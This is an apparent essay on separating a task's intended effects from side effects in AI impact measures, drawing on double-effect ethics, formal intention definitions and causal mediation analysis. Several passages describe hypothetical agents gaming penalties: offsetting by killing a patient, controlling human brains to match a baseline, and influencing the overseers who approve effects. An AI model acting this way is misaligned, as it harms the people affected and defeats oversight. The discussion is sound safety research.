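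A list of this kind is cautious, because the agent is penalized for any effect the designer forgot to include. But this also gives the agent a reason to prevent good effects that the designer forgot, such as a child the cured patient would have in five years. A broader entry, such as "The patient lives on and does as she likes", would exempt the child's birth, but it would also exempt the death of the pedestrian she kills in version (c). Lindner and colleagues' doubt about rewarding every consequence of a task applies here too, because writing the list requires the same information as writing the reward. Yudkowsky worries that if people decide which consequences go on the list, a capable agent may gain by influencing them or by looking for effects they would allow by mistake.

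As a fallback, he proposes using the measure only to choose which effects the operators review. The AI would rank the predicted effects of its plan by size, and the operators would approve or reject the large ones. This avoids drawing the boundary in advance. It would probably work well in the treatment case, since a doctor who reads "the drug damages the heart" knows at once what to do.

But people have limited time to check effects. In Yudkowsky's illustration, ten checkers can together make 40 detailed and 400 quick checks a day, so they would miss a catastrophic effect that the AI ranked as the thousandth most worrying. A reader proposed teaching the AI to predict which changes people would object to, with size as one piece of evidence. If one in a hundred big changes matters, an AI that recognises big changes should predict at least as well as someone who gives each of them a 1% chance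 of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might produce too many false alarms, or might learn a peculiar rule that fails when the AI gains new options. The ranking is also hard to keep free of values, because one patient's death has to come near the top even though it is a tiny physical change.

### Low impact and low side effects need different boundaries

How accurately the designer must draw the boundary between task and side effects depends on what it is for. Stuart Armstrong's distinction between low impact and low side effects, which he illustrated with the weather on Venus, also concerns the baseline. A low-impact AI can match its baseline by doing nothing. The designer then permits one specific change and penalises the rest. If the designer permits too few changes, the AI usually does too little.

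An AI with low side effects is supposed to produce something like a world without cancer and without terrible consequences. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can't, it has to choose among outcomes that only partly meet that goal, and people may not like its choice. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of everyone's brain. It incurs a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, but can then direct their behaviour so that every other variable ends up close to the baseline.

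A rough boundary between a task's intended consequences and its side effects may be good enough for a low-impact AI with a small task. Curing cancer, however, permits an enormous change that affects almost every variable a low-impact measure would include. If an agent is supposed to cure people without harming them, most of the difficulty is in deciding where that boundary lies.

### Whether intention draws the line

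People often separate effects by asking what someone was trying to do. A surgeon who amputates a leg is trying to save a life, and the scar is incidental. If we could read an agent's intentions, perhaps we could count the effects it intended as task effects and the rest as side effects.

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to give this difference moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same end. A traditional formulation has four conditions:

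- The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
- The agent doesn't want the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
- The good effect doesn't come about through the bad one.
- The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

The third condition translates directly into a causal graph. In versions (a) and (b) of the cancer case, the cure doesn't depend on the death, so both satisfy the condition. The doctrine would prohibit giving the drug if the arrows ran from the drug to the death and from the death to the cure, just as it prohibits a surgeon from killing one patient for an organ that another needs.

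So both deaths are side effects, but the doctrine doesn't excuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physician can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only foreseen. Giving a patient with a year to live a drug that will certainly kill her within a week also fails the fourth condition. Plausible versions of the doctrine further require the agent to minimise the harm, as doctors do when they accept the risk of tumour lysis but work to reduce it. Intention here only determines which effects are side effects, and judging the treatment still requires values to weigh a death against a cure.

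Even how people sort consequences into intended results and side effects may depend on their values. Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to call a result intentional if we disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of somebody who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where a workman is standing. If the diversion saves five people, most of us would call the workman's death a side effect. If it saves a rare wildflower, we may be tempted to say that the person intended to kill him, though the death plays the same causal part in both cases.

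### The problem of closeness

It is also unclear how narrowly an agent may describe its aim. The usual example compares two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military site and foresees that some civilians will die, while a terror bomber attacks civilians to frighten their government into surrender. The doctrine of double effect is supposed to condemn only the terror bomber. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) reports an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that even the terror bomber need not intend any deaths. His plan would work just as well if the civilians were safe in deep shelters, as long as the government believed they were dead until it surrendered.

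Philippa Foot replied that killing people is so close to making them appear dead that we must treat it as intended. McMahan thinks this rule counts too many killings as intended. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that she may intend only to stop him, though she knows he will die. If closeness makes the bomber's killings intended, it should make hers intended too. Without some rule about closeness, however, almost no killing is intended, because a plan rarely needs the death itself, and the doctrine permits nearly everything. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none has clearly resolved the problem.

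Warren Quinn proposes that harm needs a stronger justification if it comes to people because the agent deliberately involved them in something to further its purpose, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. The terror bomber meets this condition because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians. In versions (a) and (b) of the cancer case, the agent deliberately gives the patient a drug for the sake of its task, and the drug kills her, so her death needs the stronger justification. The harm to the pedestrian in (c) does not, because nobody deliberately involved the pedestrian.

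But the rule also covers every patient who dies in an operation. McMahan raises a similar objection with the case of a person who loses some liberty when summoned for jury duty. Quinn responds by applying the stricter standard only where the act would violate someone's rights anyway. McMahan's counterexample is a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping for the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him. The request violates no right, but the nephew's hope seems to change the morality of what he does. Under Quinn's restriction, an AI agent would also need a theory of rights before it could classify an effect.

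### A formal definition of intention

Human intentions are hard to observe, and it isn't obvious that a machine has any. Two papers avoid both problems by defining intention in terms of what an agent would choose under different conditions. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) defined it for an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised the definition for machine learning systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

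In a simplified notation, let *a* be the action that the agent takes, *a′* an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ Y \text{ fixed as under } a]$$

and no smaller part of *Y* is enough to make this true. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if somebody guarantees that *Y* turns out as it would have under *a*. If the alternative is then at least as good, *Y* was the agent's reason for choosing *a*.

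Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The definition allows sets of outcomes because some agents have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but would not give for only one of these reasons. Because *Y* must contain nothing superfluous, receiving the charity's newsletter doesn't count as something the donor intends.

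In the cancer case, suppose the agent earns 10 points if the tumour is gone and loses 1 point for giving the drug. It can treat the patient, which scores 9, or do nothing.

| Guaranteed even if the agent does nothing | Score for doing nothing | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The tumour is gone | 10 | Yes |
| The patient dies | 0 | No |
| The tumour is gone and the patient dies | 10 | Yes, but the death is superfluous |

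The agent intends to destroy the tumour but doesn't intend the death. The figures are the same for versions (a) and (b) because the definition is based on how an outcome affects the agent's utility, not on how it came about.

The result also holds when the agent is not indifferent to the patient's death. If the agent loses 20 points when she dies, and the drug kills one patient in twenty, treating her scores 8 on average. If her death were guaranteed in those unlucky cases even without treatment, doing nothing would score worse, so the agent still doesn't intend her death. Both papers have a similar surgical example. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, a doctor removes part of a cancerous lung because nothing else can save the patient, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

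Sorting effects by intention can fail to separate harmful side effects from effects that people want. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the table, the agent's utility depends only on the tumour, so no such path runs through the patient's death or her next forty years of life. The poisoned heart and the forty years are therefore both unintended, and an agent penalised for every unintended effect has a reason to prevent both.

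The definition does detect offsetting. In the earlier example, the agent prefers the lethal drug because the untreated patient would have died within a year. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for giving either drug and another point if she outlives the year. The lethal drug then scores 9 and the safe one 8. If somebody guaranteed that she would be dead by then in any case, the safe drug would also score 9, so by this definition the agent intends her death. A rule against intended deaths would stop this agent, but it wouldn't prevent the deaths in (a) and (b).

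### Closeness in the equations

The problem of closeness returns when someone chooses the model's variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley heading for five people. An agent can send it onto a side track that loops back toward them, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, and the collision stops the trolley, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him. They consider the second model appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, and conclude that intention depends on the model.

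An offsetting agent could benefit from this. Suppose that its penalty uses a hospital record, which changes when a monitor finds that the patient's heart has stopped. If the model has one arrow from the stopped heart to the record and another from the stopped heart to her death, the agent intends to stop her heart but doesn't intend her death. The equations reproduce Bennett's terror bomber case, and a ban on intended deaths would no longer apply.

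Which consequences count as intended also depends on the alternatives considered. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. If he saves one and this is compared only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save that person. To get the result that he also intended to spare his shoes, they include the morally better option of saving two among the alternatives. Choosing the alternatives therefore involves a moral judgement in this case, although the calculation itself contains none.

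A designer might look at the intentions of the people who set the task instead of the agent's. That seems closer to what "task effect" means, but the definition gives odd results here too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies because she values both good grades and the job they will bring. Under their definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job, because guaranteed grades would bring the job anyway. Likewise, if a hospital values both the tumour being gone and the long life that follows, the long life counts as unintended. Adding a variable that separates the value of the grades from the grades themselves fixes this, but it again makes the answer depend on the model. People also accept many effects of a cure that they don't intend under any definition, such as the hospital's loss of income.

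### Testing for intention

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition for observers who don't know the agent's utility. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route.

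The test is less clear for language models. When a user asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the new sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. In either case, the attempt to hold one outcome fixed changed something else. A tester in a simulator can hold the patient's death fixed without telling the agent anything new, but this is much harder outside a simulator.

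### Whether the boundary needs human values

Stuart Armstrong thinks that no purely formal criterion can separate a task's consequences from its side effects. His *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. The fastest route involves kicking over a bucket of water, which has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. If people only want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them is difficult. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, it can't be replaced. Always leaving the bucket alone wouldn't solve the problem, because every action does irreparable harm according to some possible set of preferences, and an agent that avoided all such harm could do nothing.

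Armstrong had made the argument more abstractly in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. In its example, an AI can either start a nuclear war or turn on a yellow light. If a utility function assigns an astronomically bad value to yellow light, starting the war is the low-impact choice. The function is absurd, but a measure that treats every possible utility function equally provides no basis for ignoring it. A commenter answered that researchers often get decent results on problems for which a general solution is provably impossible, and that a sensible AI would probably never take such a function seriously. Armstrong replied that his point was that somebody still has to say which functions are reasonable.

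Other readers tried to distinguish the buckets without asking anyone what they value. One, who posts as michaelcohen, suggested using the cost of replacement. Losing the salt mixture would set back most goals that need it by roughly the cost of making it again, so an expensive mixture automatically counts for more than a cheap one. Donald Hobson proposed looking further ahead. If the wrong salts will later make a reactor explode, kicking the bucket leads to a large physical difference, and if the water was going into the pool anyway, it doesn't. Both ideas work for the industrial bucket but help little with the widow's, because her bath water is cheap to imitate and no machinery depends on it. Her grief is a physical difference too, but a small one, and the agent has to know something about people to pick it out as important.

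Krakovna defended impact measures but did not claim that they can be free of values. If the impact penalty has a low enough weight, a robot on its way to put out a fire may kick over the bucket. Additional weights can express how much the bucket's contents matter, and the agent might infer these weights from how people have arranged their surroundings. She argued that an impact measure is useful as long as it requires less information about human preferences than fully learning them would. Armstrong replied that, in that case, they fully agreed.

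Separating side effects from the task takes less than a full account of human preferences, but how much less is still disputed. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* argues that people with very different morals and politics would still agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and needn't worry about convection currents in the air. That seems right, and such agreement may be enough for a household robot. Medicine is harder because patients and doctors disagree about how much risk to the heart is worth taking for a longer life. A designer who lists the acceptable consequences of a cancer drug therefore has to take a side.

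## Can the routes from one action to its outcomes be pulled apart?

People can agree on how a drug reaches the heart even if they disagree about how much risk to the heart a cure is worth. A designer might therefore sort effects by their causal route instead of by whether anybody wants them. For example, an impact measure could exclude everything that happens because the tumour is gone and penalise only what the drug does by other routes. It would then count the poisoned heart in version (a) of the cancer case but not the kidney failure in version (b). Leaving out the kidney failure may be wrong, but a measure based on total effects can't distinguish the two versions.

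Routes can also have opposite effects on the same outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. If the two effects balanced, the pill's average total effect on clots would be zero. An impact measure that used this average would show no impact, even though the pill had caused clots in some women and prevented them in others.

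### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call a variable that lies between an action and an outcome a mediator. In the cancer case, the mediator is the tumour. Effects that pass through it are indirect, and the rest are direct. "Direct" only means that the model shows nothing in between. In version (a), for example, the arrow from the drug to the death stands for a long chain of damage to the heart muscle.

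Let $D(t,c)$ be 1 if the patient would die with the drug set to *t* and the tumour set to *c*, and 0 if she would live. Here *c* = 1 means the tumour is gone. The simplest way to isolate the direct route is to hold the tumour in one state and change only the drug. The difference $D(1,c) - D(0,c)$ is the controlled direct effect, which can depend on the state we choose. There is no controlled indirect effect, because we can't block a direct arrow by holding another variable constant.

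Pearl defined a second kind of effect that avoids this gap. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin wants to know the drug's effect at a given dose of aspirin, which is a controlled effect. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headaches, however, wants to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would take without the drug.

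For the cancer case, let $C_1$ be the state of the tumour with the drug and $C_0$ its state without the drug. Pearl's natural effects are then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[D(1,C_0)] - \mathbb{E}[D(0,C_0)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[D(0,C_1)] - \mathbb{E}[D(0,C_0)]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over patients. For the direct effect, we imagine giving the drug but keeping the tumour as it would have been without it. For the indirect effect, we imagine withholding the drug but putting the tumour into the state that the drug would have produced. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Robins and Greenland had defined the same direct effect in 1992, under the name "pure" direct effect.

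| Version | Equation for the death | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) poisoned heart | D = T | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) tumour lysis | D = C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) pedestrian | D = C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The natural effects separate (a) from (b). They don't separate (b) from (c), because the pedestrian's death also comes about through the cure.

### When neither route is enough

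In each row of the table the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but this isn't always so. Suppose the drug weakens the heart slightly and the dying tumour releases potassium. The patient would survive either alone, but together they stop her heart. The equation for the death is then D = T × C, and the drug always destroys the tumour.

The direct effect is $D(1,0) - D(0,0)$, which is 0, because a weakened heart without the potassium keeps beating. The indirect effect is $D(0,1) - D(0,0)$, which is also 0, because a healthy heart withstands the potassium. But the total effect is $D(1,1) - D(0,0)$, which is 1. If an impact measure penalized only the direct and indirect effects and added the two penalties, an agent could kill the patient by giving the drug and receive no penalty.

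Pearl gives a harmless version of this case. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is measured with aspirin use kept as it would be without treatment. The controlled direct effect, measured with the patient taking aspirin whether treated or not, is nonzero.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives two ways to make the effects add up. Both amount to opening the routes one after the other and attributing to each the change that follows. For the drug and the potassium, the result depends on the order in which the routes are opened.

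| Route opened first | Credited to the direct route | Credited to the indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | D(1,0) − D(0,0) = 0 | D(1,1) − D(1,0) = 1 |
| Indirect | D(1,1) − D(0,1) = 1 | D(0,1) − D(0,0) = 0 |

Both rows are arithmetically correct, and the causal model gives no reason to prefer either. A designer who exempts effects that occur through the cure would therefore penalise this death fully or not at all, depending on the order. A similar problem arises when several causes or agents produce an outcome only in combination.

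Pearl shows that the order makes no difference in linear models, where each cause adds a fixed amount to the outcome whatever the others do. A linear model may be a fair approximation for a small change in blood pressure, but it is a poor one for deaths because they usually involve a threshold.

### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Most causal graphs have more than two routes. Pearl's path-specific effect generalises the idea to any selection of them. We mark the arrows on the chosen routes, then solve the equations for the new action, but in each equation we give any input that arrives along an unmarked arrow the value it would have had under the old action. The effect is the difference between the resulting outcome and the outcome under the old action.

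Separating the routes from an action to its outcomes is easy in a computer model. Interpreting the effect along one route is harder for real patients, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the exact conditions under which experiments can determine that effect.

Suppose an agent chooses between a tablet and an infusion of the same drug. Either can produce a high or a low level of the drug in the blood, depending on how the patient's body handles it. A high level destroys the tumour and also kills the patient, and a low level does neither. The impact score is 1 if the tumour is destroyed or the patient dies, and 0 otherwise. The graph has a single arrow from the choice to the blood level, and two routes from the blood level to the score, one through the tumour's destruction and one through the patient's death.

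A designer wants only the part of the effect that passes through the death. Under Pearl's method, the death must depend on the blood level that the infusion would produce, while the cure depends on the level that the tablet would produce. In an invented trial, 40 of 100 patients have a high level with the tablet and 60 of 100 with the infusion, so the total effect of choosing the infusion is to raise the average score from 0.4 to 0.6. But the trial can't show whether the patients who have a high level with the tablet would also have one with the infusion.

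| Who has a high level? | Score 1 with the tablet | Score 1 with the infusion | Score 1 if the cure follows the tablet and the death follows the infusion | Effect through the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 are among the 60 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.2 |
| The 60 are all the others | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.6 |

Every experiment gives the same result in both rows, including one in which researchers set the blood level themselves, but the effect through the death is three times as large in the second row.

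Avin and colleagues call a variable like the blood level a recanting witness, after a witness who changes his story, because it has to take one value along the chosen route and another along the blocked one. They prove that experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if some variable after the action lies on a chosen route, and both a chosen route and a blocked one lead from that variable to the outcome. If there is no such variable, experiments can determine the effect, provided that no hidden factor influences two variables in the model. The proof uses two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. With the chosen routes active, a particular outcome is certain in one model and has a probability of 5/6 in the other.

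The paper illustrates the theorem with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT affects survival other than through the antibiotics. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and is therefore a recanting witness. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in the model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

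The theorem has exceptions, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge the one for linear models. If the impact score simply added 1 for the cure and 1 for the death, the effect through the death would be 0.2 in both rows, and it would no longer matter which patients had high levels. The problem would also disappear if the agent were choosing between the infusion and no drug, because everyone's level without the drug is known to be zero. These exceptions cover many simple impact measures, but they don't cover measures that compare two active treatments and count the patient's remaining options, because those options depend on both the cure and whether she is alive.

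Avin and colleagues also show that any path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one defined by blocking only arrows that leave the action. So experiments can separate routes that divide at the action, but generally not those that divide later.

### Comparisons that nobody can observe

The natural direct effect poses a problem even without a recanting witness, because it contains the quantity $D(1,C_0)$. This describes a patient who receives the drug but whose tumour is as it would have been without it. Robins and colleagues call this a cross-world counterfactual. To learn $C_0$ for a patient, we have to withhold the drug from her, and then we can't see what it would have done.

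Researchers can estimate the average anyway if they make an assumption. Pearl's formula for the simplest case is

$$\sum_c \big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid T{=}1, C{=}c] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid T{=}0, C{=}c]\big)\,P(C{=}c \mid T{=}0)$$

The formula compares treated and untreated patients whose tumours are in the same state, and weights each comparison by how common that state is among the untreated. It is valid if knowing what a patient's tumour would do without the drug doesn't help predict whether she would die with the drug and a tumour in some given state. This could be false if, say, patients with aggressive tumours also tend to have weak hearts. Researchers can measure such factors and adjust for them, but no experiment can confirm that they have found them all, because they can't observe both the tumour's untreated state and the drug's effect on the heart in the same patient.

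In the cancer case as first described, the formula also lacks data. The drug always destroys the tumour, so no treated patient still has one, and a trial would give the same results in versions (a) and (b). A drug that sometimes failed would help, because the two versions differ for treated patients whose tumours survive.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if somebody explains how to carry out the intervention. This is occasionally possible. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in which only participants can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. The question is how the clinic would affect people's sight if they took ivermectin exactly as often as they do without one. Researchers could find out by letting people decide about the drug before telling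 them about the clinic, even though this looks like a cross-world question because knowing about the clinic may influence who takes the drug. This works because the offer of a clinic has two parts, the clinic itself and the news of it, and researchers can supply one without the other.

### Splitting the treatment

Robins and Richardson generalized this idea in 2010. They suppose that a treatment consists of components, each with its own route to the outcome, and ask what would happen if people received one component without another. For example, a nicotine-free cigarette delivers smoke without nicotine. A future trial could test the answer, because no patient has to be treated and untreated at the same time.

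Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, applied this to competing events, events that make the event of interest impossible. Someone who dies of a heart attack, for example, can't later die of prostate cancer. The paper gives the example of a three-year trial with 1,000 patients in each arm. In the treatment arm, 100 patients die of prostate cancer and 150 of other causes, compared with 200 and 50 in the placebo arm. The treatment arm has 100 fewer deaths from prostate cancer, but perhaps partly because the treatment killed some patients before the cancer could.

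Stensrud and colleagues assume that the treatment has one component that acts on prostate cancer and another that acts on other causes of death. They imagine a trial with four arms, one for each combination of the components. Robins had presented this idea at a conference in London in 2016. The real trial supplies two of the arms, and the results of the other two can be calculated under certain conditions. The made-up example below does this in the crudest way, by treating the three years as a single period in which deaths from other causes come first.

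| Cancer component | Other component | Deaths from other causes | Deaths from prostate cancer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 200 | Placebo arm |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | Treatment arm |
| Yes | No | 50 | 950 × 100/850 ≈ 112 | Calculated |
| No | Yes | 150 | 850 × 200/950 ≈ 179 | Calculated |

For the third row, we apply the treatment arm's rate of prostate-cancer deaths, 100 among 850, to the 950 patients who would be left after 50 other deaths. The cancer component lowers prostate-cancer deaths from 200 to 112. Adding the other component lowers them to 100, but only because more patients die of something else. Stensrud and colleagues call these two reductions the separable direct and indirect effects, and they always add up to the total effect.

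The order matters here too. If the harmful component comes first, deaths from prostate cancer fall from 200 to 179, and the cancer component then accounts for the remaining reduction of 79. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) points out that there are therefore two separable direct effects, one for each setting of the other component. Splitting the treatment makes the comparison testable, but it doesn't give a unique way to divide an effect that depends on both components.

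The calculation applies rates from one arm to another, which is valid under what Stensrud and colleagues call the dismissible component conditions. Among patients who are still alive and share the same measured characteristics, the risk of dying next of prostate cancer must not depend on the component that affects other deaths, and the risk of dying next of something else must not depend on the cancer component.

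An unmeasured cause of both kinds of death, such as smoking, breaks these conditions. If the treatment kills many smokers through heart disease, fewer smokers remain in the treatment arm, and the rate of prostate-cancer deaths there may look low for that reason alone. A four-arm trial could reveal this problem, though the existing two-arm data can't. This is an advantage over natural effects, which no conceivable trial could test.

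### The oestrogen trial

Stensrud and colleagues analysed a trial of diethylstilbestrol (DES), an oestrogen given to men with prostate cancer. Doctors think that DES slows the cancer by suppressing testosterone and causes heart and vascular deaths by increasing clotting factors. Castration and certain hormone-blocking drugs already provide something close to the cancer-slowing component alone, because they stop testosterone production without this added risk. Combining DES with testosterone would roughly isolate the harmful component.

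The trial had 502 patients in four treatment arms, but these arms did not correspond to the four combinations of components. Stensrud and colleagues used the 127 patients on placebo and the 125 on high-dose DES. They adjusted for age group, daily activity, haemoglobin and earlier cardiovascular disease, and estimated the three-year risk of death from prostate cancer in two ways. One method modelled deaths from prostate cancer and from other causes, while the other modelled only deaths from other causes and reweighted the patients.

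| Treatment | Risk, modelling both kinds of death (95% interval) | Risk, reweighting patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 14% (8–20) | 17% (10–24) |
| DES without its effect on other deaths | 15% (9–21) | 18% (10–26) |
| Placebo | 21% (15–28) | 23% (17–35) |

By either method, only about 1 percentage point of the reduction arises because DES kills some patients before the cancer can. The remaining 5 or 6 points come from DES acting on the cancer. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that DES mostly works by suppressing testosterone, as doctors believed. But with about 125 patients in each arm, the intervals are wide, so the split is a rough estimate. It also assumes that the four adjustment variables cover every important shared cause. Stensrud and colleagues mention that other, unrecorded illnesses could make it wrong.

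A later paper, *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020), describes two scientists who know how often a treatment is followed by kidney problems and by death, but still disagree about how it affects the kidneys. Separable effects give them a definite question to settle. Separable effects also help when a treatment can't yet be split in practice. Stensrud and colleagues discuss whether statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against dementia when they also keep people alive. Both effects probably run through cholesterol, so separating them would take something like an implant that diverts cholesterol away from the brain's small vessels. The imagined trial is clear enough, but nobody can be very confident that the required conditions hold for a hypothetical component.

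### Which version of the cancer case can be split?

Version (a) may be separable. The drug could have one component that attacks the tumour and another that poisons the heart. Doctors sometimes give doxorubicin with dexrazoxane, a drug that protects the heart, which is roughly like giving the tumour component alone. If the split is possible, we can attribute the death to the heart component and the cure to the tumour component.

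The drug in version (b) can't be split into one component that cures and another that kills. If a chemist isolated the component that destroys the tumour, it would still kill the patient, because the cure causes the death. In the four-arm trial, everyone given that component would be cured and then die, and everyone else would keep the tumour and survive the week.

This conclusion depends on how much detail the model contains. If a slower drug would clear the tumour without overwhelming the kidneys, the model needs separate variables for the speed of destruction and the final result, and it may be possible to separate the routes. Fluids can also save the patient, but they are a separate treatment, not part of the drug, and they interrupt the route at a later step.

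The drug in version (c) can't be split either, because no part of a cure makes the patient well but unable to drive. Somebody could take away her car keys, but the keys aren't part of the treatment. Under separable effects, the kidney failure and the road accident therefore fall in the same class, as they did under natural effects. A designer who wants to treat them differently needs a criterion other than routes, such as the involvement of other people or what the agent could foresee. Whether the treatment in (b) has harmed a patient who would have died within the year anyway is a separate question.

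Even where a split is possible, calling one component's effect "direct" requires another condition. According to *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020), the term is justified when neither component affects a shared cause of the two events. If the tumour component also caused severe weight loss, which made both death and relapse more likely, its effects would no longer follow a single route.

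Recent work has brought the definitions closer together, but this dependence on subject knowledge remains. In *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint*, Deng, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) study vaccines whose effect on infection runs partly through antibodies and partly through competing events. They divide the total effect into three parts: one through the antibodies, one through the competing events and one through neither. They do this using natural effects, separable effects and a third approach that draws the mediator at random from a chosen distribution. In certain settings, all three approaches lead to the same formula for the data.

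*Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) finds the same agreement between natural and separable effects, and concludes that researchers can reinterpret one as the other if they accept that the treatment can be split. The shared formula is convenient for estimation, but it gives the same numbers under either interpretation, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the drug really has two components.

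### Agents that gain nothing by certain routes

An agent's designer can also use routes to control what the agent has a reason to do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from "delicate" states, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. They give the example of people's political beliefs. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs an agent should promote, but an agent that recommends articles could earn more clicks by making its readers' tastes more predictable.

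The method leaves the delicate state out of the agent's calculation. Let *a* be an action under consideration, *ā* a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the course the delicate state would take after the default. The agent scores *a* by the reward it would receive if it took *a* while the delicate state followed $Z_{\bar a}$. Up to a constant, this score is the path-specific effect of *a* on the reward along the routes that avoid the delicate state.

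Farquhar and colleagues can then apply a result from Everitt and others about instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it could do better or worse by controlling that variable separately from everything else. For a single decision, a causal graph allows this incentive only if a route runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Ward and colleagues require the same kind of route for an outcome to be intended, so by their definition an agent without one doesn't intend to influence the delicate state.

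In a small test environment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues note that a penalty of 11 points for pushing would also have worked, and they intend their method for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

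If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average score to 1.43. They present this as sensible flexibility. But the agent also has no reason to pull anyone out of the water, because its objective ignores both good and bad influences on the person's position.

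The same is true in the earlier cancer example of offsetting, where the agent scored higher with the lethal drug than with the safe one. If the designer declares the patient's survival delicate, the agent calculates as if she will be dead by the end of the year whichever drug it gives, as she would be without treatment. Both drugs then score 9, so the agent no longer gains by killing her. But it doesn't lose either, so it might pick the lethal drug at random. This holds for both versions (a) and (b), because the method cuts the connection between her death and the reward, however the drug kills her.

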